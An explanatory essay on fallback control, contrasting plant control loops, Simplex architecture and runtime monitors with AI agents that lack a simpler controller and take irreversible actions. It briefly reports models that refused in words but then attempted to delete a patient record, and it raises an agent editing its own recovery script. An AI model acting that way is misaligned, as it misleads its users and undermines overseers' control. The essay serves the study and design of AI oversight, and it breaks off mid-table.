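# Missing fallback layers and irreversible actions in AI agent deployment

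## How a process plant returns control to its basic loops

Many process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, have an advanced computer controller that tunes the process to save energy or raise output. Beneath it are much simpler controllers that can run the process on their own. If the advanced controller performs badly, the operators switch it off and the simple ones keep the process running. An AI agent that edits databases, sends messages or moves money usually has no such simple controller beneath it, and many of its effects are irreversible.

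An *agent* is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. A *tool call* is one request by the agent to a program or service, such as running a command, writing a record or sending an email. Some tool calls touch only the agent's own workspace. Others have an *external effect*, meaning they change a system or affect a person outside that workspace, as when the agent makes a payment or deletes data on another company's server. *Fallback* is a simpler, trusted way of operating that takes over when someone switches off the advanced system. *Reversal* means returning something already changed to its earlier condition. A system can have one without the other, as process plants have had good fallback for decades but have never been able to reverse much.

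### The layers of plant control

The lowest layer consists of field devices, which are sensors that measure the process and actuators, such as valves and pumps, that change it. The regulatory loops directly above them, also called base-layer regulatory control, hold pressures, flows, levels and temperatures at set values. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the three parts of a loop. An instrument measures one variable. A controller compares the measurement with its *setpoint*, the value the loop should hold, and computes a correction. An actuator, usually a valve, applies the correction. Most of these controllers run the PID (proportional, integral, derivative) algorithm, which combines the present error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. AIChE puts the number of PID loops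 worldwide at about 5 billion. *Seamless PID–MPC Hybrid Control*, by Norlund, Hägglund and Soltesz, describes single plants with thousands of them, in structures that engineers have often built up over several decades.

An advanced controller works one level above the basic loops, using many variables together to adjust their setpoints. It is usually a model predictive control (MPC) system, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and calculates the best adjustments within the limits. A learned controller, trained on data or in a simulator, can fill the same role.

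The setpoint connects each loop to the layer above. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, notes that a regulatory loop's setpoint is either a constant or a number supplied by that layer. The loop does the same arithmetic whether an optimiser computed the setpoint a second ago or an operator typed it in last week, and this is the main reason fallback is easy in a plant.

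The layers also run at different speeds. Skogestad recommends that each layer respond four to ten times more slowly than the one beneath it. Part of the reason for four is that a first-order loop with time constant τ covers a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the distance to a new setpoint by time t, which is 63% after one time constant and 98% after four. The lower loop has therefore nearly reached its old target by the time the upper layer issues a new one. Skogestad (2026), in *PID is the future of Advanced Control*, gives the example of a distillation column with three stacked loops, whose time constants are 15 seconds, 150 seconds and 25 minutes. If the slowest loop stops issuing targets, the faster ones should already be close to their last targets, and the operators have some minutes to think.

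Engineers keep the safety shutdown system separate from the control loops, typically with its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the loops cannot disable it too. When a measurement passes a dangerous limit, the system brings the equipment to a safe condition, usually stopped. This ends production, unlike a fallback, which lets production continue.

### The handover, step by step

The handover often starts when an operator distrusts what the advanced controller is doing and turns it off. If the controller breaks a limit that engineers set for it, software can withdraw its authority without an operator. Messages from the controller may also stop arriving because a computer crashed or a network failed. Plants detect this with a *watchdog timer*, a countdown that restarts whenever a new message arrives. If the countdown reaches zero, the receiving device treats the sender as failed.

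Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual*, written for a field instrument with a PID controller inside it, sets out the sequence. In normal running a computer keeps sending setpoints to the PID controller, which is in a mode named remote cascade. Engineers fix in advance how long the controller may wait for a renewed value. Once that time has passed, the status of the incoming setpoint changes to bad, and the controller stops following it and drops to a lower mode. Yokogawa's name for this is mode shedding. How far the controller drops is again a setting that engineers choose beforehand:

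| Mode after shedding | Where the target comes from | What moves the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Another controller in the plant | The PID loop |
| Automatic | The setpoint a user entered | The PID loop |
| Manual | There is no active target | A person; until then the valve stays put |

Another setting determines whether the controller can return to computer control on its own. With "normal return", the controller keeps remote cascade as its target mode, so it can follow the computer again once good data arrive. With "no return", it also drops that target, and the computer can't resume control until someone allows it.

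In this arrangement, the advanced controller hands back control by ceasing to write the setpoint. The basic loop keeps measuring the process and moving the valve throughout, and only the source of its setpoint changes. The Yokogawa instrument also has a remote output mode, in which the computer sends the valve position directly. This mode bypasses the PID calculation, so a handover has to bring the calculation back into the loop while the process is running.

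The loop then needs a target, or setpoint, and manufacturers offer more than one way to choose it. Honeywell's *UDC 3300* controller can return to its own last setpoint or adopt the last one the host computer sent. If it switches to manual instead, it can freeze its output or move it to a failsafe value. Beckhoff's *Behavior in the event of communication errors* describes a similar choice for power plants, between a default setpoint and the last valid one.

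The right choice depends on why the handover happened. After a network failure, the last target was probably a good one, and keeping it disturbs the process least. But if an operator switched off a controller because it was setting the wrong temperature targets, a loop that keeps the last target will hold the plant at the wrong temperature.

### Bumpless transfer

A loop that takes over a valve from some other controller can jolt the process at the moment of switching. Without its derivative term, the PID formula reads:

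output = K × error + I

Here K is the gain, the error is the setpoint minus the measurement, and I is the loop's accumulated integral term. If K = 2 and the error is 1.5, the first term is 3. Suppose the advanced controller left the valve 62% open. If I = 59, the output is 62 and the valve does not move. If I is still 45 from the last time the loop controlled the valve, the output is 48 and the valve closes by 14 percentage points at once.

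Bumpless transfer prevents this by setting I before the loop takes over. McMillan's *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* gives the International Society of Automation dictionary's rule that the bias equals the manual output minus the gain times the error, which is 62 − 2 × 1.5 = 59 in the example. The loop then corrects the error gradually, because I grows at a rate of K × error ÷ integral time. With an integral time of five minutes, the valve would initially open at 0.6 points a minute.

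An idle controller can also follow the real valve position continuously, so that it is nearly ready to take over at any time. Control engineers call this tracking. Skogestad recommends it but points out that it leaves a gap between the computed output and the real one. If the error stays at 1.5 and the tracking time equals the integral time, the idle controller settles at I = 62 and its computed output is 65, three points too high. To close the gap, Skogestad suggests adjusting the constant part of the formula at the moment of switching.

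Practice varies on whether the setpoint should move as well. The engineer whose question McMillan answers reported that 99% of uses of the term in that engineer's plants included a matched setpoint. With a matched setpoint, the setpoint jumps to the current measurement when the loop switches to automatic, so the error becomes zero and the loop holds the process where it is. McMillan considers a smooth valve transition compulsory for every loop and a matched setpoint optional. A handover can therefore be smooth and still leave the plant at a bad operating point until somebody enters a better setpoint.

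### Learned controllers in working plants

Google's 2018 data-centre cooling system is an early example of AI directly controlling large equipment. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its control cycle, which repeats every five minutes. A program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The program discards low-confidence actions, then picks the combination that should use the least energy within its safety constraints.

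The program checks its chosen actions against constraints the operators defined, and the data centre's local control system then checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system automatically fails over to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, and control then passes to the on-site rules and heuristics.

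Gamble and Gao report an average energy saving of about 30% against the historical baseline, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier. That figure covers only the time when the AI controlled the cooling. They don't report how many failovers occurred or how the cooling behaved during one, so the case is better evidence for the design than for how it performs under failure.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later trial in two commercial facilities that went further by making the existing controller the default. The learned controller sent recommendations, which each facility began to accept only when an operator at Trane, the building-management company, flipped a switch. Control returned to the existing controller automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because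 of a bug or conflicting constraints. Either side could also disable the learned controller by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume control.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports energy savings of 13% and 9% at the two sites compared with Trane's controller. It adds that the learner tuned the targets of a trusted controller rather than operating the equipment directly. The survey does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), because no public primary source establishes that Google used it there.

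The longest-running example is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which covers a 2026 conference sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, a learned controller has run there in closed loop for more than four years. Engineers trained it on a simulator. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. In January and February 2022, the controller ran the process for 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product. Over the following year, it cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control.

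The ENEOS controller works within rule-based limits. The plant's basic loops run on a network of computers called the distributed control system (DCS), whose alarms and interlocks stay active while the AI runs. If operators stop the AI, the column returns to conventional DCS operation.

In conventional operation, people have to control the two valves in question by hand, while the rest of the plant can fall back on automatic loops. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* quotes plant staff who had tried and failed to automate those valves with the DCS and with advanced process control. Before the AI arrived, operators adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes. Staff also recalled that during the 35-day run several operators telephoned to ask whether they might stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators evidently knew how to stop it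 but were unsure whether they should.

The same approach is also used at a second site. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that several coordinated learned controllers now run acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing production control system to use its safety functions.

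Government agencies now ask for this kind of arrangement. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (3 December 2025) carries the names of nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computer systems that run physical equipment. The agencies ask owners of critical infrastructure to give every AI-enabled process failsafes that "revert to traditional automation or manual" control. They also ask for thresholds at which control defaults to non-AI systems, and for incident plans that cover how to bypass or replace the AI. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. The guidance is voluntary, and each operator decides what the thresholds should be and how to show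 that the failsafe works.

### The conditions behind a working fallback

These handovers depend on conditions that are easy to overlook, because most plants acquired them without planning for AI at all.

In both cases, the fallback existed before the AI. ENEOS deliberately left alone the loops that already worked well and used the AI where they did not, and the building trial started from the old controller. The simpler controls had run the equipment for years, so nobody had to invent them after the more advanced ones failed. A plant can lose this fallback, however. Norlund and colleagues observe that MPC has in many cases replaced parts of the control that PID loops used to handle. Where engineers have removed the old loop, the plant has nothing to fall back on.

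A loop that receives setpoints from above also runs every second, so a fault in it will probably show up before anyone needs it in an emergency. Norlund and colleagues propose a way to keep the loop running even when the advanced controller needs direct access to the valve. Their MPC adds a correction w to the PID output v, so that the valve receives u = v + w, and a single parameter determines how freely the MPC may act. Setting w to 0 fully restores the original loop. In simulations of a tank that separates copper minerals from waste rock, several versions kept the tank's level within bounds after a 25% drop in inflow. One version, which intervened only when the level would otherwise cross a limit, slightly overshot the limit when it had no measurement of the inflow. Suddenly removing the MPC would still move the valve by whatever w was at that moment, unless the PID's integral term had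 absorbed the difference first.

The basic loop also uses the same actuators as the advanced controller, so it can do something about nearly any situation the advanced controller has steered the process into. This shared hardware becomes a weakness when a valve sticks or a sensor fails, because both controllers lose the ability to act or measure at the same moment.

Finally, somebody has tested the fallback. McMillan wants any change to a control system to be simulated realistically, under both normal and abnormal conditions. The nine agencies likewise want AI systems tested outside production before they reach live equipment. The useful test for a fallback is to turn off the advanced controller at an awkward moment and watch what the loops and the operators do.

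### Limits of handing back

A plant can usually hand control back to its basic loops, but the exceptions are common enough to matter, and some come from problems in the loops themselves. *Untapped Advanced Control Capabilities in Modern Distributed Control Systems* (2020) calls it a widespread fact that many MPC installations exist to overcome deficiencies in the regulatory control beneath them. In such a plant, switching off the advanced controller exposes the weak loops it was compensating for.

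Bad tuning can also persist because the obvious fix makes it worse. Skogestad describes this problem in a process that accumulates, such as the level in a tank. To avoid slow oscillation, the product of the controller's gain and its integral time must be at least 4/k′, where k′ measures how fast the level moves in response to the valve. Engineers often set the integral time too short, and the loop begins to cycle. The operator naturally lowers the gain, which reduces the product further and worsens the cycling, until the operator gives up and leaves the loop oscillating. Handing control back to that loop would return the plant to automatic control, but the oscillation would continue.

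The handover to manual control can itself be hazardous. Control Global's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024) describes a fired heater during a plant start-up, when the energy content of the fuel gas was varying widely. The measured temperature went off the top of its scale. By default, the controller treated this as a faulty signal and switched to manual, holding its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. In the busy start-up nobody noticed the change of mode, and the heater nearly burnt. The default is sensible because a broken thermocouple should not make a loop cut off the fuel, but in this case the high reading was real. The software had an option to accept such readings as good, but it was off by default, and few of the people who now support these systems would know to look for it.

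A plant can keep all its basic loops and still lose the skills to run valves by hand or to tell whether the loops work. CISA and its partner agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. At Yokkaichi, those skills are the fallback for two valves that operators have not routinely worked for years. In the 2026 workshop slides, Skogestad argues that expertise in simple control schemes is dying out in industry, and that people turn off good ones because they do not understand them.

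Even a faultless handover to the basic loops does not undo damage that has already happened. In the copper process that Norlund and colleagues study, air bubbles carry valuable mineral upward to form a froth, which flows over the rim of the tank for collection. An abrupt change in inflow can push the level far enough off to destroy the froth layer and disrupt the yield, or to make the tank overflow and send waste material on to the next stage. The loop then brings the level back to its setpoint, within minutes if it works well, but it does not recover the mineral that went out with the waste or return the waste that has already gone downstream. Someone has to deal with the lost copper by other means.

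## Why an AI agent usually has no simpler controller to return to

The handover from an advanced controller to a basic loop is one case of a general design called the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it for systems that contain software too complex to verify. Verifying software means establishing, by proof or exhaustive checking, that it always does what it should. The design combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. An AI agent usually has only the high-performance controller and, at best, parts of the monitor.

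### The Simplex architecture

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that is simple enough to verify. The fast program runs first and must finish by a deadline. It can only rearrange the items, because a small verified component carries out its moves and cannot add, change or delete anything. When the fast program finishes, a checker confirms the order in one pass through the list. If the order is wrong or the deadline has passed, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, but it takes longer when Bubble Sort is needed.

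Bubble Sort can take over at any moment because the fast program can reorder the list but cannot lose any items, and Bubble Sort can start from any order. AI agents rarely work under a similar guarantee that a fallback could recover from whatever they have done.

It may be impossible to tell whether a command to a physical process is correct, so Sha proposes checking the state in which the command would leave the system. If the simple controller could still stabilise the system from that state, the command goes ahead; otherwise the monitor rejects it. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal control software is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The new software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the old laws can handle.

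Runtime assurance is the broader term for systems that check a controller's commands during operation and override the dangerous ones. The unverified controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up.

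Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers from reversionary controllers. A recovery controller, like the one in the F-16, gets the system out of danger and returns control as soon as possible. A reversionary controller takes over the remaining tasks and completes them, perhaps less well. A plant's basic control loops are reversionary, so they are a full fallback. For AI agents, a recovery controller is often the most that anyone can provide.

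### When the monitor has to switch

The timing of the switch depends on two sets of states. The safe set S contains every state that breaks no safety rule. The recoverable set R contains the states from which the simple controller, if it took over now, would keep the system inside S from then on:

R = {x in S : φ(t; x) is in S for all t ≥ 0}

Here φ(t; x) is the state the system reaches after the simple controller runs for time t from state x. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the edge of R as the switching condition. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference between S and R with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything, so it is in S, but it can no longer stop in time, so it is outside R.

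Suppose a tank overflows when its level passes 10 m. The monitor checks the level every ten seconds, and the advanced controller can raise it by at most 2 cm a second, or 0.2 m between checks. The simple loop needs time to close the inlet valve, so the level can rise by up to 0.3 m after the handover. S therefore includes every level up to 10 m, and R includes handovers at levels up to 9.7 m.

The monitor must switch before the level reaches 9.7 m, because the level can rise 0.2 m between readings. If the monitor reads 9.6 m and leaves the advanced controller in charge, the next reading could be 9.8 m, and even an immediate switch would then let the level reach 10.1 m. From 9.5 m, the next reading can be at most 9.7 m, where the simple loop can still just hold the level at 10 m. The switch must therefore come at 10 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 9.5 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*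 (2020) describes the general technique of shrinking R by a margin based on the system's maximum rate of change and the time between checks.

Because of this caution, the advanced controller can never use the top half-metre of the tank. The 0.3 m is a worst case, and a monitor that also measured the inflow could often switch later. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem for path-following robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. Their monitor adjusts its estimate of R to current conditions and can choose among several simple controllers. They tested it in simulation and on a physical robot, and report that it kept the system safe under injected faults. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The method needs equations for how the robot moves, which engineers have.

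### The same parts in a half-finished migration

Suppose a company asks an agent to move a million customer records into a new database with a different layout. The agent writes the conversion code as it goes, copies the records in batches, and redirects the company's programs to the new database one at a time. After 600,000 records, somebody notices that the agent has been dropping the country code from phone numbers. By then, the billing program uses the new database, but the web shop still uses the old one.

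| Part | Tank | Half-finished migration |
|---|---|---|
| State | Level and inflow | Which records the agent has copied and in what form, which program uses which database, which requests are still pending |
| Safe set S | Level at or below 10 m | No lost records, and no program acting on wrong or outdated ones; nobody has a complete list of rules |
| Recoverable set R | Levels up to 9.7 m at handover | Undefined until there is a simple controller |
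| Simple controller | The level loop | None for the whole job |
| Monitor | Switches at 9.5 m | Partial checks, such as comparing record counts |

The tank's state comes from a few instruments, while the migration's state is spread across two databases, several programs and the agent's own record of its work. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) points out that current agents have no explicit representation of state. An agent relies on the language model's implicit understanding of the text accumulated during the task, and that understanding can be wrong.

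Even a perfect log would leave gaps, because services sometimes fail to answer. If the request to write batch 601 times out, the records may or may not be in the new database. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) proposes tracking every state that fits the evidence and allowing an action only if it is safe in all of them. Resending the batch could create duplicates if the first attempt succeeded, and skipping it would lose records if the attempt failed, but looking up the batch first is safe either way. The safety guarantee holds only if the outside service behaves according to a declared model, which somebody has to write for each service.

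Engineers can write down parts of S, for instance that both databases must hold the same number of customers at the end. Writing down all of S is harder because the task is open-ended. For example, the finance department may run a monthly export that reads the old layout, which nobody mentions until it fails. A migration also has to pass through states that would be unacceptable as end states, such as the two databases holding different data. Whether such a state is safe depends partly on how long it lasts.

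R is missing for a more basic reason. Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety in this sense belongs to a system together with its controller, so without a simple controller there is no R to calculate. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the available response matters, using simulated robot arms run by AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers saved the complete state at short intervals and restarted runs from those points many times. In one set of tests, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which the AI model had an estimated chance of success of at least 50% if it simply carried on. That number rose to 34 when a short scripted recovery movement was also available, with the same saved states.

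The migration has no such script. The company is moving these records for the first time, so no earlier program has done the whole job, and the agent improvised the conversion.

Switching the agent off doesn't make the situation safe either. A car can stop in a safe place, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues give it a safe circle to fly. The half-finished migration has a similar problem, because the web shop keeps saving new addresses in the old database while the billing program keeps sending invoices to the addresses in the new one. Starting again repeats the work on 600,000 records, while carrying on risks building on the faulty phone numbers. Zhang and Liu (2026) describe this dilemma in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* and add that a saved state is not necessarily a suitable place to resume.

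A Simplex design is still possible in physical systems that use large AI models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose one for vehicles and robots, with a verified safe controller that intervenes when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. They give the large models an assisting role and seek formal guarantees only where engineers can specify correct behaviour. Yu and colleagues consider adapting the design to agents that work through software tools to be an open question.

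### Five candidate fallbacks

Stopping and waiting is the easiest fallback to provide, although it leaves the task unfinished. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates AI advice to plant operators, counts holding, verifying and escalating as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the AI lacks authority. To pause properly under the criteria in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an agent must hold or cancel queued operations, preserve a checkpoint, report that it has paused, and wait for explicit permission to resume, so ending its process is not enough.

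Waiting is safe if nothing outside depends on the unfinished work, as with a draft report, but not if the situation gets worse by itself. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI driver that refuses to steer as the car approaches an obstacle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers provide a way to redirect an agent without ending its whole workflow.

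Unnecessary stops also waste work. In the robot study, a stop meant resetting the scene and starting the task again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that, even with an ideal detector that caught every failure immediately, the unnecessary resets would outweigh the savings from early stops if false alarms interrupted more than 2.0–3.3% of otherwise successful runs. The limit is low partly because most runs succeed, so even a small false-alarm rate interrupts many good ones.

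An earlier version of the model can attempt any kind of task, including the rest of the migration, and it is a sensible choice if the latest update introduced the fault. But unlike the 747's control laws, it isn't simple, and nobody has verified it.

An earlier version of the model may also share the fault. Yu and colleagues asked seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four of them, from four different developers, refused in words but then attempted unsafe actions. Llama 3.1 did this and its predecessor Llama 3 did not, so in that pair the earlier version would have been the better choice. These were single runs of models that are now old, so they cannot show how often models share faults. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to expect shared faults, which is that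 leading models have much of their training data in common. An earlier version would also inherit the agent's notes and its 600,000 converted records, and might assume that the country codes were left out on purpose.

A fixed script comes closest to a Simplex fallback, because engineers can read and test it beforehand. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) includes local deterministic rules among its reduced modes, for when a remote model is unavailable. For the migration, a script could copy the remaining 400,000 records or point every program back to the old database.

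A recovery script can do harm in a state its programmer did not foresee. Pointing the billing program back to the old database would hide any invoices that exist only in the new one. The scripted movement in the robot study froze the arm, in some cases lowered and released the object, then drew back and returned control to the AI model. This movement made more failures recoverable in the tests described above, but made recovery less likely under other conditions. Sha's design also requires that the unverified software cannot corrupt the simple controller. An agent that can edit the folder containing its own recovery script does not meet that condition.

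Narrower permissions leave the agent running but limit what it can do. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) proposes read-only or search-only operation after a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. In its hospital example, an agent that tries to open the records of patients outside a clinician's list drops to a restricted diagnostic mode. In the migration, a read-only agent could list the faulty phone numbers and compare the two databases for whoever takes over, but could not repair anything. If the agent loses write access after deleting an old record but before saving the new one, the record stays missing until someone else restores it. The same model is also still interpreting the data, so its report may repeat the original mistake.

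The workflow that the agent replaced is the only possible fallback that has done the whole job before. If clerks used to handle refunds, they can finish the ones in the queue if they can read what the agent has left behind. A one-off migration never had such a workflow. Where one did exist, it decays as the clerks move to other jobs, the company cancels the software licence, and the volume of work outgrows the people who remain.

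A company can at least track whether anyone could still take over. The runtime contract in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) names an owner for the safe fallback, sets a response deadline, and records queue length and reviewer load.

### Agents with a predecessor, and attempts to build one

Agents that take over an established routine may have a simpler controller to return to. For example, an agent that processes refunds follows a procedure that people or ordinary software used to carry out. Each refund is short and mostly separate from the others, so a supervisor can stop the agent between two refunds without leaving either half finished, and the old procedure can start with the next one. A company could follow the example of the Boeing 777 by keeping the old procedure in working order and giving the agent only cases that the old procedure could take over. The problem is much harder for long,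 open-ended tasks such as the migration, where no earlier procedure exists and most stopping points leave something incomplete.

The fallback also need not be simple. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. This makes a fallback easier to find, but the checks must predict where a command leads. They can do this for aircraft, which follow known equations of motion, but no comparable model predicts what a payment company's servers will do with a half-processed batch of requests.

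Pandya and colleagues instead train a fallback. They begin with a number ℓ that measures the distance to failure. For a shopping agent that must leave its user enough money for the month, ℓ is the bank balance minus the monthly cost of living. They then define a safety value:

V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. V is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on, and the recoverable states are those where V is at least zero. Suppose the balance is $3,000 and the cost of living is $2,000, so the margin ℓ is $1,000. If the agent has already committed the user to a non-refundable payment of $1,500 next week, and no other money is due in or out, the margin will fall to −$500 whatever the agent does. V is therefore at most −$500, even though today's margin is positive.

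The agent sees only text, such as a web page, so Pandya and colleagues trained a model to estimate V from that text. The model also substitutes a safer action when the proposed one would make V negative. They tested the method in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. It detected danger more accurately than existing text-based filters and kept agents away from collisions and bankruptcy without reducing task performance.

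The trained policy supplies a controller where none existed, but it is an approximation rather than a verified program. Someone also has to define ℓ and provide a simulator in which the agent can fail repeatedly. Both tasks are manageable when the condition concerns a bank balance, but much harder when it is that a company's customer data are in order.

### Soteria's verified plans

When an ordinary safety filter blocks an agent's action, the agent has to improvise from its current state. Soteria, a system from November 2026 (He, Desai and colleagues, *SOTERIA*), instead gives the agent a plan that an automated verifier has checked before the agent calls any tool.

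Preparation happens once for each field of work. A language model turns the written policy and the tool descriptions into formal rules, which people then check and correct. Some rules apply to a single tool, such as a rule that a payment must be positive. Others apply to a sequence of calls, such as a rule that before cancelling a reservation, the agent must confirm that the passenger has not yet flown. The system also prepares sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds.

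For each task, the language model assembles a plan from these sub-plans. The verifier checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible path obeys the policy. He and colleagues show a plan that looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the past 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan because no step checks whether the passenger has already flown. The model can then retry up to eight times. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the strongest partly verified one.

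While the agent works, a monitor checks each proposed tool call and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can also see a flowchart of the remaining steps, which becomes simpler as results arrive. After a block, the agent looks in the flowchart for another permitted step, and if it finds none, it has to rely on its own reasoning. The plan can also require a later action, such as reading a file after changing it to confirm the result. An ordinary filter can block a file change that breaks a rule, but it can't make the agent do this later check.

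He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks. Of these, 50 involved airline reservations, 114 involved retail orders, and 43 came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs with files and terminal commands. Soteria had no policy violations with any model on any benchmark, while the best baseline result was 93% of tasks without one. Its average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best baselines, counting only tasks that the agent finished without a violation. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, were:

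| Benchmark | Unguarded agent, violations allowed | Best baseline, no violations | Soteria, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The gains are large for customer service, where standard procedures cover most requests. The Toolathlon jobs are closer to a migration, and Soteria failed more than four-fifths of them. The unguarded agent completed more, but well over half of the jobs it completed involved a violation.

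The monitor prevented the violations. In airline tests with two smaller models, verified plans without the monitor still led to 12 and 22 violations. Adding the monitor reduced both counts to zero and raised the success rates from 50% to 60% and from 38% to 62%.

All of this depends on what people specify beforehand. The three benchmarks needed 24, 33 and 41 formal rules, and each set took a few hours to write. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the count of zero applies to the final rules. The tool descriptions have to be accurate too. If a tool returns a result that its description rules out, Soteria aborts the task because the plan is no longer reliable. In the middle of a migration, that would leave the company with a stopped agent and two databases that don't match. A company planning its first migration would also have to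 work out most of the rules itself, without the kind of written policy that an airline has for cancellations.

### One layer of checks or three

Soteria's rules concern the agent's tool calls and the data that pass between them. In their position paper, Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can establish that an agent is safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. They propose three layers:

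- The user layer checks the plan against instructions and policy before the agent observes anything.
- The operational layer checks whether the present conditions are ones in which the system has approval to act.
- The functional layer checks the action while it is under way.

Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. Its plan can satisfy every policy and still be wrong for today because one room is closed for a clinical procedure. A resident may then step into the corridor while the robot is moving, which no check before departure could have detected.

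If the three layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the whole system is safe with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. This lower bound is 97% when each layer is 99% reliable, but only 85% when each is 95% reliable. It holds even if the layers tend to fail together.

Agent-C, an earlier system, had perfect conformance on airline and retail tasks, but Bensalem and colleagues classify it as covering only instructions and policy. Much the same applies to Soteria, although its monitor uses results that arrive during the task. In the migration, an agent could follow every written rule and still redirect the web shop during its busiest hour of the year.

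The case for exactly three layers is more convincing for robots than for software agents, because the functional layer deals with speed, force and collisions, which have no obvious equivalent for a database agent. The paper includes no experiment, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that existing statistical methods cannot yet estimate the probabilities reliably for agents. Operators would also have to re-estimate them whenever they changed the model. When conditions fall outside the approved range, Bensalem and colleagues propose restricting the plan or handing over to a person, but the architecture does not itself provide a way for either to finish the task.

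## Which effects of an agent's actions can be undone

How much of an agent's work can be undone depends partly on the actions themselves and partly on what has happened since. If the company in the migration example found someone to finish the job, the 600,000 converted records would still lack their country codes, but the company could restore them from the old database, which still holds the full phone numbers. The billing program may also have sent invoices to outdated addresses, and the company can't undo the disclosure to strangers who opened them.

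### The agent's context and the state of the world

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's state into two layers. The *epistemic state* is the agent's context, which holds the information it has gathered during the task and the beliefs it has formed from that information. The *world state* consists of the changes the agent has made to its environment, including changes to files in its own workspace and external effects. Software can always return the context to an earlier point by deleting everything after it, but the world state can be restored only as far as the agent's actions are reversible.

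Suppose an agent emails a customer at step 25 of a task and goes wrong at step 40, so its operator rolls the context back to step 20. The email is still in the customer's inbox, but the agent continues as if it had never sent it and may well send it again. Rollback also can't recover the time and computing already spent, so Zhai and colleagues leave them out of their model.

### Four classes of action

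Zhai and colleagues sort actions by their effect on the world state:

| Class | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | The action does not change the world state | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible (R) | A second action exactly cancels the first | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable (K) | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves the world in an acceptable state | Sending an email, then a correction; booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
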